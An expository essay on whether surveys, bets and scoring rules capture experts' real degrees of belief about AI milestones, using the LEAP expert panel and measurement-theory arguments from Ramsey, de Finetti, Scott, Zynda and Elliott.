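# Do Bets and Scoring Rules Measure What Experts Believe About AI Milestones?

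## What it means to measure an expert's degree of belief

Nobody has data on AI systems that do not exist yet, so people who want to plan for them ask experts how likely various advances are, and the experts usually answer with probabilities. In the late summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, with a million-dollar prize for solving each. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially assist in solving one, by the end of 2040.

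A *milestone* is an AI achievement of this kind whose occurrence or date someone forecasts. Forecasts of milestones tend to reach policymakers as statements about what experts believe, and Murphy and colleagues present theirs that way, writing that the panel tracks the "quantified beliefs of experts". But researchers observe only a number on a survey form or the price someone paid for a bet, so they need a reason to think that this number tracks what the person believes. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have argued for about a century over what that reason could be.

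The 60% figure could describe the world, if there is some objective chance that AI does this by 2040 and the experts are estimating it. It could also describe what goes on in the experts' minds, or little more than how people behave when a form requires a number between 0 and 100. Even if it describes minds, it is a median and need not match any one expert's belief. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) took it from a survey round that 277 experts completed, after some weighting to make the respondents resemble the wider population of experts. A quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. If individual answers don't reflect what the experts believe, the median corrects for this only to the extent that the errors cancel out. If the errors all go in the same direction, for instance because everyone in a field gains from sounding bullish, the median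 will be off in that direction too.

A person's *credence* in a proposition is their degree of belief in it, which theorists usually represent by a number from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). The probability the person states is their *report*. It can differ from their credence, since people can lie, guess, round off or misread the question. An *elicitation* is any procedure for getting a person to reveal their credence, and its *validity* is the extent to which the result reflects that credence rather than something else, such as a wish to look bold.

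The simplest way to learn an expert's degree of belief, or credence, is to ask for it. Bets and scoring rules also attach a consequence to the answer. In a bet, a person buys a ticket that pays a fixed sum if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket serves as an estimate of their credence, so 60 cents for a one-dollar ticket suggests 60%. A scoring rule grades a stated probability after the outcome is known, giving better grades to probabilities closer to what happened. Under a *proper* scoring rule, forecasters expect the best grade from stating their actual credence. Both methods depend on the expert caring about the money or the grade in the right way and having no other stake in the answer.

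### Three questions about one number

A person who questions an expert's forecast of 60% may doubt that the expert has a numerical credence at all, that the reported figure matches that credence, or that the forecast is accurate. People arguing about expert forecasts often confuse these three doubts.

An economist on the panel who has never thought about the Riemann hypothesis might type 60 because the form requires a number. She may already have had a definite degree of confidence. Or she may have had only a loose sense that the hypothesis was more likely true than not, in which case 55 or 70 would have expressed it just as well, and her answer was precise only because she had to give a number. Elliott (2024) points out in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* that theorists disagree about what a degree of belief is. Some think it is an explicit judgement of probability, made on the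 spot. Others, including Elliott, think it is an implicit attitude that can influence someone's thinking and choices without their noticing. If it is an on-the-spot judgement, the economist comes close to creating her degree of belief by answering, and has little room to be sincerely mistaken about it. If it is an implicit attitude, it may have existed before anyone asked, she may have no special insight into it, and her sincere answer can still be wrong.

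Whether what an expert reports matches their credence depends partly on their motives. Murphy and colleagues list this among the standing difficulties of expert surveys, noting that people have limited time and that even those who engage thoughtfully may report what they would like to happen instead of what they expect. They also note that much of the earlier work on AI timelines paid respondents for taking part, regardless of how good their forecasts were.

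An expert's forecast is accurate to the extent that it matches what happens, whether or not the expert believes it. If the Millennium Prize question resolves as yes, the experts who said 90% will have been more accurate than those who said 20%, but the outcome won't indicate whether either group said what it believed.

An honest forecast can miss badly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a later round of the same panel. The median expert predicted that the top score in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, would be 14%. A model soon scored 33%. Nothing suggests that the experts were hiding their real views. AI probably just advanced faster than they expected.

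A forecast can also score well while misstating what the forecaster believes. Suppose an engineer at an AI company privately gives some milestone a 40% chance but reports 90%, because the company is raising money and a low number would embarrass it. If the milestone is reached, any sensible scoring rule will grade the 90% above the 40% that the engineer actually believed, even though the report overstated the engineer's credence by 50 percentage points.

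A policymaker who only wants to know what will happen might not mind this, and might hire the engineer. But many uses of expert surveys depend on the reports being beliefs. These include comparing economists with computer scientists, checking whether a profession has changed its mind since last year, and finding out whether two camps really disagree or are only performing for different audiences.

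### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The 60% comes from LEAP, a panel that is one of the more careful attempts to ask AI experts for probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and planned to survey it monthly for at least three years. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave. By then, the surveys had begun to repeat questions from the first wave.

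Over the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The institute puts the same questions to 60 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the public. Some groups of experts were more likely to respond than others. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, made up 14% of the invited experts and 28% of those who responded, while employees of the leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues reweight the answers to correct for this and find that the headline results hardly change. This gives some reassurance that the panel represents the field, but it doesn't show whether any one panelist's number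 matches that panelist's credence.

Each survey has five or six forecasting questions and takes the median expert 44 minutes. For some questions, such as the Millennium Prize one, experts give the probability of an event. Others concern a quantity, such as the share of American work hours in which people will use generative AI. For these, experts usually give three values, which they think the true value has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. For a few questions, they give a single best estimate. They also write out their reasons.

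An expert receives $2,000 for a full year, or $166.67 per survey, whatever the answers are. The institute adds prizes for accuracy, calculated with proper scoring rules, and for the best written reasons. The fixed fee gives experts a reason to take part, but only the accuracy prizes give them a reason to report their credences. A prize that may depend on the state of mathematics in 2040 may be only a weak incentive for a professor with thousands of citations and a reputation to protect. Witkowski (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, observes that forecasters who are paid their proper scores do best by telling the truth, but that most real contests reward only the top-ranked forecasters, so participants care about beating the others. Murphy and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that large prizes for the best performers can reward forecasts more extreme than the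 forecaster believes.

### A credence in what?

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, and a forecast question defines that proposition through its *resolution criteria*, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. The answer to the Millennium Prize question is yes if there are credible reports from the Clay institute that AI has found a solution, or that humans have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. The help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians agree that the AI's contribution was original and important and probably could not have come about without AI. Without such reports, the answer is no.

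These rules can strongly affect a forecast, as Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The question had three deadlines, at the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040, and Mayland gave them 2%, 40% and 80%. The 2% has little to do with AI. Mayland read the Clay institute's rules and found that it accepts a solution only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. A solution would therefore have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. Mayland was pleased to find this because it allowed a forecast close to zero, which would do well under the scoring rule.

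This is honest, and it is what a scored forecaster ought to do. But Mayland's 2% is mostly a credence about a committee's timetable, not about whether AI will solve a famous problem by 2027. The survey's written criteria do not mention the two years, so another panelist could reasonably have read "credible reports" more loosely and given a higher number while holding the same view of AI. Mayland's 40% for 2030 was about twice the experts' median of 20.4%. Some of that gap may be disagreement, since Mayland had put a lot of weight on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away, and others may not have seen it. Some of the gap may also come from how other people read the criteria. We cannot separate the two from the numbers alone, and Mayland warns that with a loosely defined question "you might get 100 people forecasting 100 different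 questions".

LEAP's first wave provides a clearer example, in which the error came after the experts had answered. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, and asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one as the best match at the end of 2030. The institute can score the answers by polling the panelists in December 2030. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal objected that the expected share of panelists choosing a scenario and the probability of that scenario are different quantities, and that even an ideal reasoner would give them different numbers. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects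 a quarter of the panelists to look at the same facts and call them rapid. She should answer 25%, even though her credence in the rapid scenario is zero. The institute revised its wording, according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*, but maintained that the main findings were unaffected. Even if every expert was sincere, careful and well paid, the 23% did not measure their credence in rapid progress.

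### Assigning numbers and finding values

All of this assumes that there is something 60% could describe correctly or incorrectly. Elliott distinguishes two things called measurement. The first is assigning numbers to a quantity so that relations among the numbers mirror relations in the quantity. Longer things get bigger numbers, for example, and on the usual scales two rods laid end to end get the sum of their separate numbers. The second is a procedure for finding the value in a particular case, such as holding a tape measure against a rod. Elliott calls the first *quantitation*, a word he takes from the philosopher Mario Bunge, and contrasts it with elicitation.

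Quantitation of credences means explaining which facts about an expert make 0.6 a better number for their degree of belief than 0.5. These might be facts about how the expert's beliefs compare in strength, or about how those beliefs combine with desires to produce preferences. Elicitation means finding out what the expert's credence is, and bets, surveys and scoring rules are methods for doing that. Either can be done well while the other is done badly. A theorist might explain perfectly what 0.6 represents without knowing how to find out whether the economist on the panel has that credence, and researchers can collect thousands of survey answers before anyone has explained what the numbers measure.

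Elliott's treatment of length shows why a credence should not be defined as whatever the bet or the survey yields. Suppose each rod in a series is longer than the one before by less than the eye can detect. Every neighbouring pair looks equal, yet the last rod is plainly longer than the first. If "same length" meant "looks the same when compared", the rods would be both the same length and not. So the comparison is best seen as an imperfect guide to a quantity that exists apart from it. Scientists design such procedures from theories about when the readings will track the quantity, and they track it only over some limited range.

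The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek compare eliciting credences to using a thermometer, which can be reliable in one range and fail in another. A mercury thermometer works well in ordinary weather but is useless below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes. Its failure in an Antarctic winter doesn't show that Antarctica has no temperature, or that the thermometer can't measure a fever. Eliciting a credence through a small bet on tomorrow's rain, from someone who understands the terms and has no stake in the weather, is like using the thermometer in ordinary weather. Eliciting one through a scored forecast about 2040, from an expert whose salary, shares and standing all depend on AI, may be more like using it in Antarctica, so success with the rain bet is not yet evidence that the forecast measures what the expert believes.

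To check whether a method measures belief accurately, we also need to know what its numbers mean. The engineer who believed 40% and said 90% was off by 50 points, but that is informative only if a 50-point difference in credence means something, and it is not obvious that it does. Perhaps the engineer only ranks milestones from more to less likely.

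## When a number for a belief carries more than an ordering

If the engineer only ranks milestones, then 41 and 42 label two of the engineer's beliefs as well as 40 and 90 do, because both pairs put the beliefs in the same order. A 50-point overstatement would then have no definite meaning. Philosophers and psychologists approach this problem through the *representational theory of measurement*, a general account of how numbers can describe things that are not numerical.

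The account starts from relations that we can describe without numbers, such as one rod being at least as long as another, or two rods laid end to end matching a third. A scale assigns each rod a number in a way that mirrors these relations. A *representation theorem* gives conditions under which such a scale exists. One condition is that if one rod is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first is longer than the third. A *uniqueness result* specifies how much freedom we have in choosing the numbers. With length, we can choose the unit, and that choice determines every other number.

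Elliott sorts scales by how much of this freedom remains, using a classification that the psychologist S. S. Stevens published in 1946.

| Scale | Changes that give an equally good scale | What survives every such change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Order | Ranks in a race |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Ratios of differences | Celsius temperature |
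| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Ratios | Length |
| Absolute | None | Everything | A count of people |

The hottest temperature on record in Australia is 50.7 °C, more than double Antarctica's record of 19.8 °C. In Fahrenheit, the two records are about 123 and 68, so the Australian one is less than double. Neither scale is more correct, so "more than twice as hot" reflects the choice of Celsius rather than the weather. But the Australian record is just over halfway between the freezing and boiling points of water on both scales. Measurement theorists call a numerical statement *meaningful* if it is either true on every equally good scale or false on all of them, so only the claim about "halfway" is meaningful here.

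When an expert gives one milestone a 60% chance and another 30%, we can ask whether "twice as likely" describes the expert's beliefs or only reflects the scale we chose. A temperature halfway between freezing and boiling is halfway in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, but 60°C is "twice as hot" as 30°C only in Celsius.

### From comparisons to probabilities

The most basic judgements to build on are comparisons of the form "this is at least as likely as that", which people can make without numbers in mind. In 1931 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti set out conditions that such comparisons should meet. The person can compare any two events, and the comparisons are transitive, like those of the rods. No event is less likely than an impossible one, and a certain event is more likely than an impossible one. Finally, a comparison stays the same when both sides are joined by "or" to an event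 that cannot happen together with either, which is roughly like laying the same length of rod end to end with each of two rods. For example, if at most one of rain, snow and fog can happen, and rain is at least as likely as snow, then "rain or fog" is at least as likely as "snow or fog".

Any ordering that comes from probabilities meets these conditions. It would be convenient if the reverse held too, so that any ordering meeting them could come from probabilities. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed in 1959 that it does not, using events built from just five outcomes. Call the outcomes A to E, suppose that exactly one will happen, and imagine a forecaster who makes four judgements:

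- A is more likely than "B or D".
- "C or D" is more likely than "A or B".
- "B or E" is more likely than "A or D".
- "A, B or D" is more likely than "C or E".

If these comparisons came from probabilities, the four events on the left would have a larger total probability than the four on the right. But on each side, A, B and D appear twice and C and E appear once, so the totals must be equal, and no probabilities fit the comparisons.

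De Finetti's conditions still allow the forecaster to hold all four judgements. If the outcomes A to E have weights 39, 9, 20, 29 and 60, ordering all 32 possible events by total weight gives the first three judgements. "A, B or D" weighs 77 and "C or E" weighs 80, with no other event between them. These two events share no outcome and together include all five, so nobody can add a further event to both or remove a shared one. Swapping their order therefore breaks none of de Finetti's conditions, and it produces the fourth judgement.

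The logician Dana Scott gave a condition in 1964 that rules this out. It applies to two equally long lists of events where, whatever happens, the same number of events on each list come true. The left and right sides of the forecaster's judgements are two such lists. (If A happens, two events on each side come true.) If someone finds every event on the left except the last at least as likely as its partner on the right, Scott's condition requires them to find the last event on the right at least as likely as its partner on the left. The forecaster violates this condition. Scott proved that, for finitely many outcomes, an ordering meets this condition and de Finetti's simpler ones exactly when at least one set of probabilities matches the ordering.

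Unfortunately, "at least one" can mean many. Suppose a milestone could arrive by 2030, between 2031 and 2040, or after 2040 if at all. A cautious expert assigns these possibilities credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a bullish expert assigns them 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. The three possibilities combine into eight events, including the impossible event and the certain one.

| Event | Cautious expert | Bullish expert |
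|---|---|---|
| Impossible event | 0 | 0 |
| After 2040 or never | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 2031 to 2040 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| After 2030 or never | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| By 2030 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Any time except 2031 to 2040, or never | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| By 2040 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Certain event | 1 | 1 |

Both columns rise from top to bottom, so the two experts agree on every comparison. Both are coherent, and the problem Kraft and his colleagues found cannot arise with fewer than five outcomes. But these comparisons fit any credence in arrival by 2030 that is above 50% and below 100%. If the experts' beliefs consisted only of comparisons among these eight events, believing 60% would be the same as believing 90%.

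A purely ordinal reading of credences would be hard to reconcile with how people use probabilities. Suppose each expert cares only about the average payoff and can choose between $1 if the milestone arrives by 2030 and $2 if it does not. The cautious expert, who gives arrival 60%, expects 60 cents from the first offer and 80 cents from the second, so takes the second. The bullish expert, who gives it 90%, expects 90 cents and 20 cents, so takes the first. Elliott uses a choice like this to argue that a merely ordinal notion of credence carries too little information for decision theory, and says the same about theories of evidence. Suppose someone gives two milestones probabilities of 80% and 90%, and gives 72% to both happening. Since 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, this person treats them as independent, meaning that news about one would not change their view of the other. Changing the figures to 79%,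 89% and 71% keeps the same order among all sixteen events that can be defined from the two milestones, but the milestones are no longer independent.

### A lottery with 100 tickets

Theorists get a single set of probabilities by assuming a richer supply of events to compare. One such assumption, *solvability*, is that whenever one event is at least as likely as another, some further event makes up the difference exactly. With finitely many outcomes, this forces every outcome with any chance of happening to be equally likely, so each of the three periods would have to get a third. Elliott describes a milder assumption that also allows outcomes with probabilities of a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth. The first is as likely as the other three combined, so it must be a half, and the second is as likely as the last two combined, so it must be a quarter. There is no reason to expect an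 expert's beliefs about AI to fit such fractions.

A lottery can supply the missing events. If exactly one of 100 tickets will win and an expert thinks they are all equally likely to, she must give each a probability of 1%. She can then judge whether the milestone is more likely to arrive by 2030 than the winning ticket is to be one of numbers 1 to 60. If the milestone seems more likely than tickets 1 to 60 but less likely than tickets 1 to 61, her credence is between 60% and 61%. If the milestone and tickets 1 to 60 seem equally likely, it is exactly 60%. With 1,000 tickets, the range would narrow to a tenth of a percentage point. The cautious expert above would rank the milestone below tickets 1 to 80 and the bullish expert would rank it above them, so the lottery shows a difference between them that the first eight events did not.

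Nobody has bet anything here, and the expert has used numbers only as labels on tickets. The only remaining choice is which number to assign to an event that is certain to happen, which by convention is 1 or 100%. Credences then have a ratio scale, like length, so "twice as likely" is meaningful, and the engineer who believed 40% but said 90% overstated the belief by 50 tickets.

All this depends on the expert having the comparisons. Her judgements about all 300 combinations of the three periods and the 100 tickets would have to satisfy Scott's condition. Probably few people have a settled view on whether a milestone is more likely than 60 tickets but less likely than 61. An expert may find it clearly more likely than 45 and clearly less likely than 70 but have no view about the numbers between, in which case a range describes her belief better than a single number. Her comparisons are still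 meaningful, but they support only "between 45% and 70%", and the form requires a more precise answer.

Modelling beliefs as probabilities also requires a person to give a statement at least as much credence as anything that implies it and, on the usual approach, to give 100% to a statement that holds in every logically possible world. A true mathematical conjecture holds in all of them, so a mathematician who is unsure about one doesn't fit the model. This is awkward for forecasts about whether AI will prove some conjecture, which depend partly on whether the conjecture is true. Elliott tries loosening the model by counting statements as incompatible when the person considers them incompatible. This allows some departures from logic but still rules out many ordinary ones.

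### Measuring belief and desire together

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, took another approach in a 1926 essay. People's preferences depend on both what they believe and what they want, so Ramsey worked backwards from preferences to infer both at once. Scientists can do something similar with discomfort, which depends on temperature and humidity. By finding how much extra humidity feels as bad as a given rise in temperature, they can compare steps on one scale with steps on the other.

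Ramsey's method uses gambles of the form "this prize if the event happens, that prize otherwise". Suppose an economist would rather have a sabbatical than a new laptop, and a coin toss decides which she gets. If she doesn't care which prize goes with heads and which with tails, she must consider heads and tails equally likely. If a trip to a conference then appeals to her as much as tossing the coin for the sabbatical or the laptop, the trip is halfway between them in desirability. Repeating this with other prizes yields quarters and eighths, and eventually an interval scale for how much she wants things.

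Now offer her the sabbatical if the milestone arrives by 2030 and the laptop if it does not. Her credence in the milestone is the fraction of the distance from laptop to sabbatical that this gamble covers:

credence = (value of the gamble − value of the laptop) ÷ (value of the sabbatical − value of the laptop)

If the laptop is worth 0 to her, the sabbatical 100 and the gamble 60, her credence is 0.6. Multiplying all the values by nine and adding one gives an equally good scale of desirability, on which the laptop is worth 1, the sabbatical 901 and the gamble 541. The formula then gives 540 ÷ 900, which is again 0.6. Desires have an interval scale, like Celsius temperatures, but a credence is a ratio of differences in desirability, so it is the same on all such scales. On Ramsey's account, then, credences have an absolute scale as long as we keep this rule for combining beliefs with desires.

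The method assumes that the economist gives consistent answers whichever prizes we use, and that she wants the sabbatical just as much whether or not the milestone arrives. Asking for the fair price of a bet is a shortcut for the same procedure that uses dollars in place of desirabilities. The theorem guarantees that her credences in an event and in its not happening add up to 1, but otherwise puts few limits on them, so she doesn't have to be a perfect logician. Elliott counts this as a reason to prefer Ramsey's approach to the one based on comparisons alone.

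Bradley (2004) argues in *Ramsey's representation theorem* that Ramsey was trying to measure partial belief, and that he adapted mathematics Otto Hölder had developed for quantities such as length. People often read theorems like Ramsey's instead as arguments that rational people must have probabilities. Ramsey left the details unfinished because he thought completing them would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". The 100-ticket lottery measures belief to about two decimal places, which is probably more precision than most experts' beliefs about 2040 have.

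### Rival numbers for the same preferences

A well-known objection to Ramsey's approach is that other numbers fit the same preferences. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that these numbers need not obey the laws of probability. Multiplying the economist's credences by nine and adding one turns her 60% into 6.4, her 40% that the milestone will not arrive by 2030 into 4.6, and certainty into 10. The new numbers are not probabilities on any scale, since 6.4 and 4.6 add up to 11, which is more than the 10 assigned to certainty.

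The standard way to value a gamble is to multiply the desirability of each prize by the credence in getting it, and add the results. The new numbers require one more step, which is to subtract each prize's desirability from its product before adding. Every gamble is then worth exactly nine times what it was before, so every preference stays the same. We therefore need a reason to call 0.6, rather than 6.4, the economist's real degree of belief. One answer Zynda considers is that only what the two sets of numbers share is real. Zynda takes this to be the ordering, in which case the economist's beliefs would only rank milestones, as the engineer's do.

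Elliott replies that almost any measurement would fail this test. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, an undated draft on Elliott's website, includes a rival scale that raises 10 to the power of each credence and multiplies where the usual rule adds. It turns 60% into about 3.98 and 90% into about 7.94, and even the ratios of differences change. Elliott does the same to length with an invented unit, the "schmeter", on which one metre is 2, two metres is 4 and four metres is 16, so that making something twice as long squares its number. People still treat "twice as long" as meaningful. The relation it describes appears as doubling on scales that represent laying end to end by addition, and as squaring on scales that represent it by multiplication.

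So whether a numerical statement is meaningful depends on the form of representation we choose. Zynda could change the credences only by also changing the rule that combines them with desires. If we keep the usual rule, the ratios between credences are fixed. Elliott compares this to Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. The law would look bizarre if we measured acceleration in schmeters, even though nothing about the bodies would have changed.

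This seems a good answer to Zynda, but not every rival set of numbers is just a change of notation. The Elliott-site draft also considers rescaling the desires separately for each possible state of the world. Suppose the economist has a credence of 50%, not 60%, but every prize is worth 1.2 times its usual value to her if the milestone arrives and 0.8 times if it does not. Since 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, she values every gamble exactly as she would with a credence of 60% and ordinary desires. These numbers describe a different person, who is less confident and has a stake in the outcome. The draft treats the nine-times-plus-one and power-of-ten versions as other ways of writing the same credences, and this one as a different psychology. We cannot tell which of the two people she is from her choices among gambles alone.

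Eriksson and Hájek are among the philosophers who object that theorems like Ramsey's only show that someone chooses *as if* they had certain credences and desires. Elliott agrees, but says the theorems were never meant to prove that people have them. We start with a psychological theory, roughly that people do what they think most likely to get them what they want, and use the theorem to explain what the numbers mean within that theory. This is reasonable, and physics works in much the same way. But it means a credence measured like this is only as trustworthy as the theory behind it, including what the theory assumes about the person's desires.

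Eriksson and Hájek conclude, more radically, that we should treat degree of belief as a primitive concept. We would not define it in terms of preferences or anything else, but accept it because of its role in our best theory of rational belief and decision. They imagine a Zen monk who is indifferent among all outcomes. Ramsey's method would have no preferences to use, and the formula would divide zero by zero, yet the monk could surely think rain more likely than snow. A primitivist can tell Zynda that the economist simply has the credences she has, and that numbers that misstate them are wrong even if they predict all her choices.

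Elliott responds to the monk example by saying that a credence is a state that typically affects choices. The monk can have one even if it never affects his choices, because he would act on it if he came to care about something. The two sides may not be so far apart on measurement. Primitivism gives us a reason to think that there is something in the monk's head to measure, but it doesn't explain why 0.6 should represent it rather than 6.4. A primitivist still needs something like the lottery or Ramsey's gambles to explain that. Primitivism also doesn't help much with the economist who may have a stake in the milestone, because we can be sure that one of the two descriptions is true without knowing how to find out which.

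### What averaging experts' numbers presupposes

Surveys combine numbers from hundreds of experts. A meaningful scale for each expert isn't enough to make their numbers comparable, because one expert's 60 might express a stronger belief than another's.

We can put everyone's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 100, but that doesn't show that two people at 60 want something equally much. Credences are easier to compare between people. If two experts both regard the same 100 tickets as equally likely to be drawn, and both think a milestone is exactly as likely as a draw from tickets 1 to 60, they have measured its likelihood on the same scale. In Ramsey's method, the units of each person's desires cancel out in the division, so we can compare the credences of someone who wants things intensely with those of someone who hardly cares. These comparisons only work if the experts share a way of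 turning belief into numbers. Two panelists don't share one if one types 60 because 60 tickets felt about right and the other types 60 because it seemed a polite way to say "probably".

Taking a median requires weaker assumptions about the numbers than taking an average. The figure of 60% for the Millennium Prize question is a median, and if we changed everyone's answer in the same order-preserving way, the same expert would stay in the middle. But such a change can reverse a comparison of averages. Suppose two economists both say 50%, while one computer scientist says 10% and another says 80%. The economists' average is higher, at 50% against 45%. If we square every number, which keeps the order and leaves 0 and 1 where they were, the economists average 25% and the computer scientists 32.5%. So "economists are more confident on average" is meaningful only if credences are measured on more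 than an ordinal scale.

LEAP uses averages for its scenario questions because, as Murphy and colleagues explain, each expert divides 100% among the options and averages preserve that total. Medians often add up to a different total. If three experts divide their 100% among slow, moderate and rapid progress as 60/30/10, 30/60/10 and 10/30/60, the medians are 30, 30 and 10, which add up to only 70.

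An average of experts' probabilities can also have features that no expert's beliefs have. Suppose one expert gives each of two milestones 90% and both together 81%, while another gives each 10% and both together 1%. Each expert treats the milestones as independent. Their averages are 50% for each milestone and 41% for both together. If the milestones were independent, the average for both would be 25%, so the averages imply that the milestones are strongly linked.

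LEAP's most ambitious use of the numbers is to separate uncertainty from disagreement. For questions about quantities, such as the one about AI and work hours, Murphy and colleagues combine the experts' ranges into one pooled distribution, which they describe as the outcomes predicted by "the average expert". They then divide its variance, the average squared distance from its mean, into variance within experts, which reflects uncertainty, and variance between experts, which reflects disagreement. Suppose one expert's distribution centres on 10% of work hours and another's on 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each expert is 100. The two centres are each 10 points from their mean of 20%, so the variance between experts is also 100, and each part accounts for half of the total. Across all the questions in the first three waves that let experts express uncertainty,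 49% of the variation was within experts and 51% was between them.

This would show that experts are about as unsure of themselves as they are at odds with each other only if the widths of their ranges meant the same thing as the gaps between their central estimates. The width of an expert's range depends on what a 25% and a 75% chance mean to that expert, while the distance between two experts' central estimates depends much less on this. If everyone's real uncertainty were twice as wide as the range they gave, with the centres unchanged, the within-expert variance would be four times as large, and its share of the total would rise from 49% to about 79%.

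## Bets and market prices as measures of belief

Replacing the survey form with a trade is one way to give a panelist's answer of 60 a definite meaning. The panelist names a price for a ticket that pays $1 if a milestone arrives by 2030, and someone else then chooses whether to buy the ticket from her or sell it to her at that price. In the 1930s de Finetti proposed defining a person's probability for an event as their *fair price*, the price at which they are equally willing to buy or sell.

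The engineer who believes 40% now has a reason not to say 90%. If the engineer named a price of 90 cents, the other party could sell them a ticket they think is worth 40 cents, for an expected loss of 50 cents. Naming 10 cents would also be a mistake, because the other party could then buy the ticket for 30 cents less than the engineer thinks it is worth. Forty cents is the only price at which the engineer expects to lose nothing whichever side the other party picks.

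If a credence is defined as a price, an engineer who names 90 cents out of loyalty to the company has a 90% credence, and nobody can ask whether the price matches the belief. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey held the weaker view that prices measure credences, as thermometers measure temperature, but are distinct from them. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, trace the thermometer comparison to a paper Jeffrey published in 1956. They think that Ramsey arguably held the same view and that de Finetti wavered between it and the definition. A person whose price differs from her belief refutes the definition, but on Jeffrey's view she only shows that the method doesn't work on people like her.

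Even on Jeffrey's view, we can read a 60% credence off a price of 60 cents only if several things are true of the person:

- She would take either side of the bet at that price.
- Each extra dollar is worth the same to her, whatever happens. (Someone who dislikes risk may pay less than 60 cents for a ticket she thinks 60% likely to pay.)
- She values a set of bets at the sum of what she would pay for each one.
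- The offer of the bet tells her nothing about the event.
- Making the bet doesn't change how likely the event is.

An honest, clear-headed expert can have no single fair price for a bet. If her belief only supports a range from 45% to 70%, she might buy a contract that pays $1 if the milestone is reached for less than 45 cents, sell it for more than 70 cents, and decline to trade in between.

### Sure losses and sure gains

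Suppose the economist would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the milestone arrives by 2030, and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it does not. If she buys both, she spends $1.10 and gets $1 back, because exactly one ticket will pay. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*, and 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) introduces the subject with a pair of bets that also loses 10 cents. According to the Dutch book argument, a rational person's credences must obey the laws of probability, because prices that break those laws expose a person to guaranteed losses.

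The trap is harder to see with three tickets. Suppose she thinks 40 cents is a fair price for "by 2030", 30 cents for "2031 to 2040" and 60 cents for "by 2040". The last should be 70 cents, because it covers the same years as the other two. A bookmaker sells her the first two tickets for 70 cents and buys the "by 2040" ticket from her for 60, which leaves her 10 cents down. If the milestone arrives by 2040, one of her tickets pays $1 and she owes the bookmaker $1. If it doesn't, no ticket pays, so she loses 10 cents either way. If she had priced "by 2040" at 80 cents, the bookmaker could have reversed each trade and she would still have lost 10 cents.

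John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved in 1955 that this cannot happen to someone whose prices obey the laws of probability. But the argument assumes that the economist will accept all three trades because she would accept each one alone, and a person who saw the trap would refuse the last. It also assumes the connection we are trying to test, between people's degrees of belief and their betting prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that a fault in the prices can count as a fault in the beliefs only if the two are linked.

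Hájek points out that if the economist considers her three prices fair, she should be equally willing to trade in the opposite direction, selling the two cheaper tickets for a total of 70 cents and buying "by 2040" for 60. She then gains 10 cents whatever happens. Her inconsistent prices expose her to a sure gain as well as a sure loss, so it isn't obvious why we should call the inconsistency a defect. Hájek answers this by noting that people accept bets that are better than fair as well as fair ones. Anyone can make a sure gain from better-than-fair bets, for example by paying 90 cents for a ticket that is certain to pay $1. But only someone with inconsistent prices can be led into a sure loss by trades that each look fair or better to them.

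With that repair, the argument gives a decent reason for prices to be consistent, but no reason to think that consistent prices match what anyone believes. The engineer who thinks the milestone has a 40% chance could name 90 cents for it and 10 cents against it. The engineer would expect to lose money at those prices but would not be certain to, so no bookmaker could build a Dutch book from them.

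### Puritans and team owners

Eriksson and Hájek challenge the link between belief and price with examples of people who have beliefs that their betting doesn't show. A puritan who disapproves of gambling takes no bets, yet can be more confident of rain than of snow. The owner of a sports team may refuse to bet against it out of loyalty, even when its chances look poor.

Both have counterparts among AI experts. A professor who thinks it undignified to wager on the future of mathematics has no fair price to observe. An employee who would feel like a traitor selling tickets on her company's success resembles the owner. Suppose she gives the company a 40% chance of success, but backing her colleagues is worth 15 cents a ticket to her. She will pay up to 55 cents, and an observer who ignores her loyalty will overestimate her credence by 15 points. Ramsey compared this difficulty to separating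 two forces that act together.

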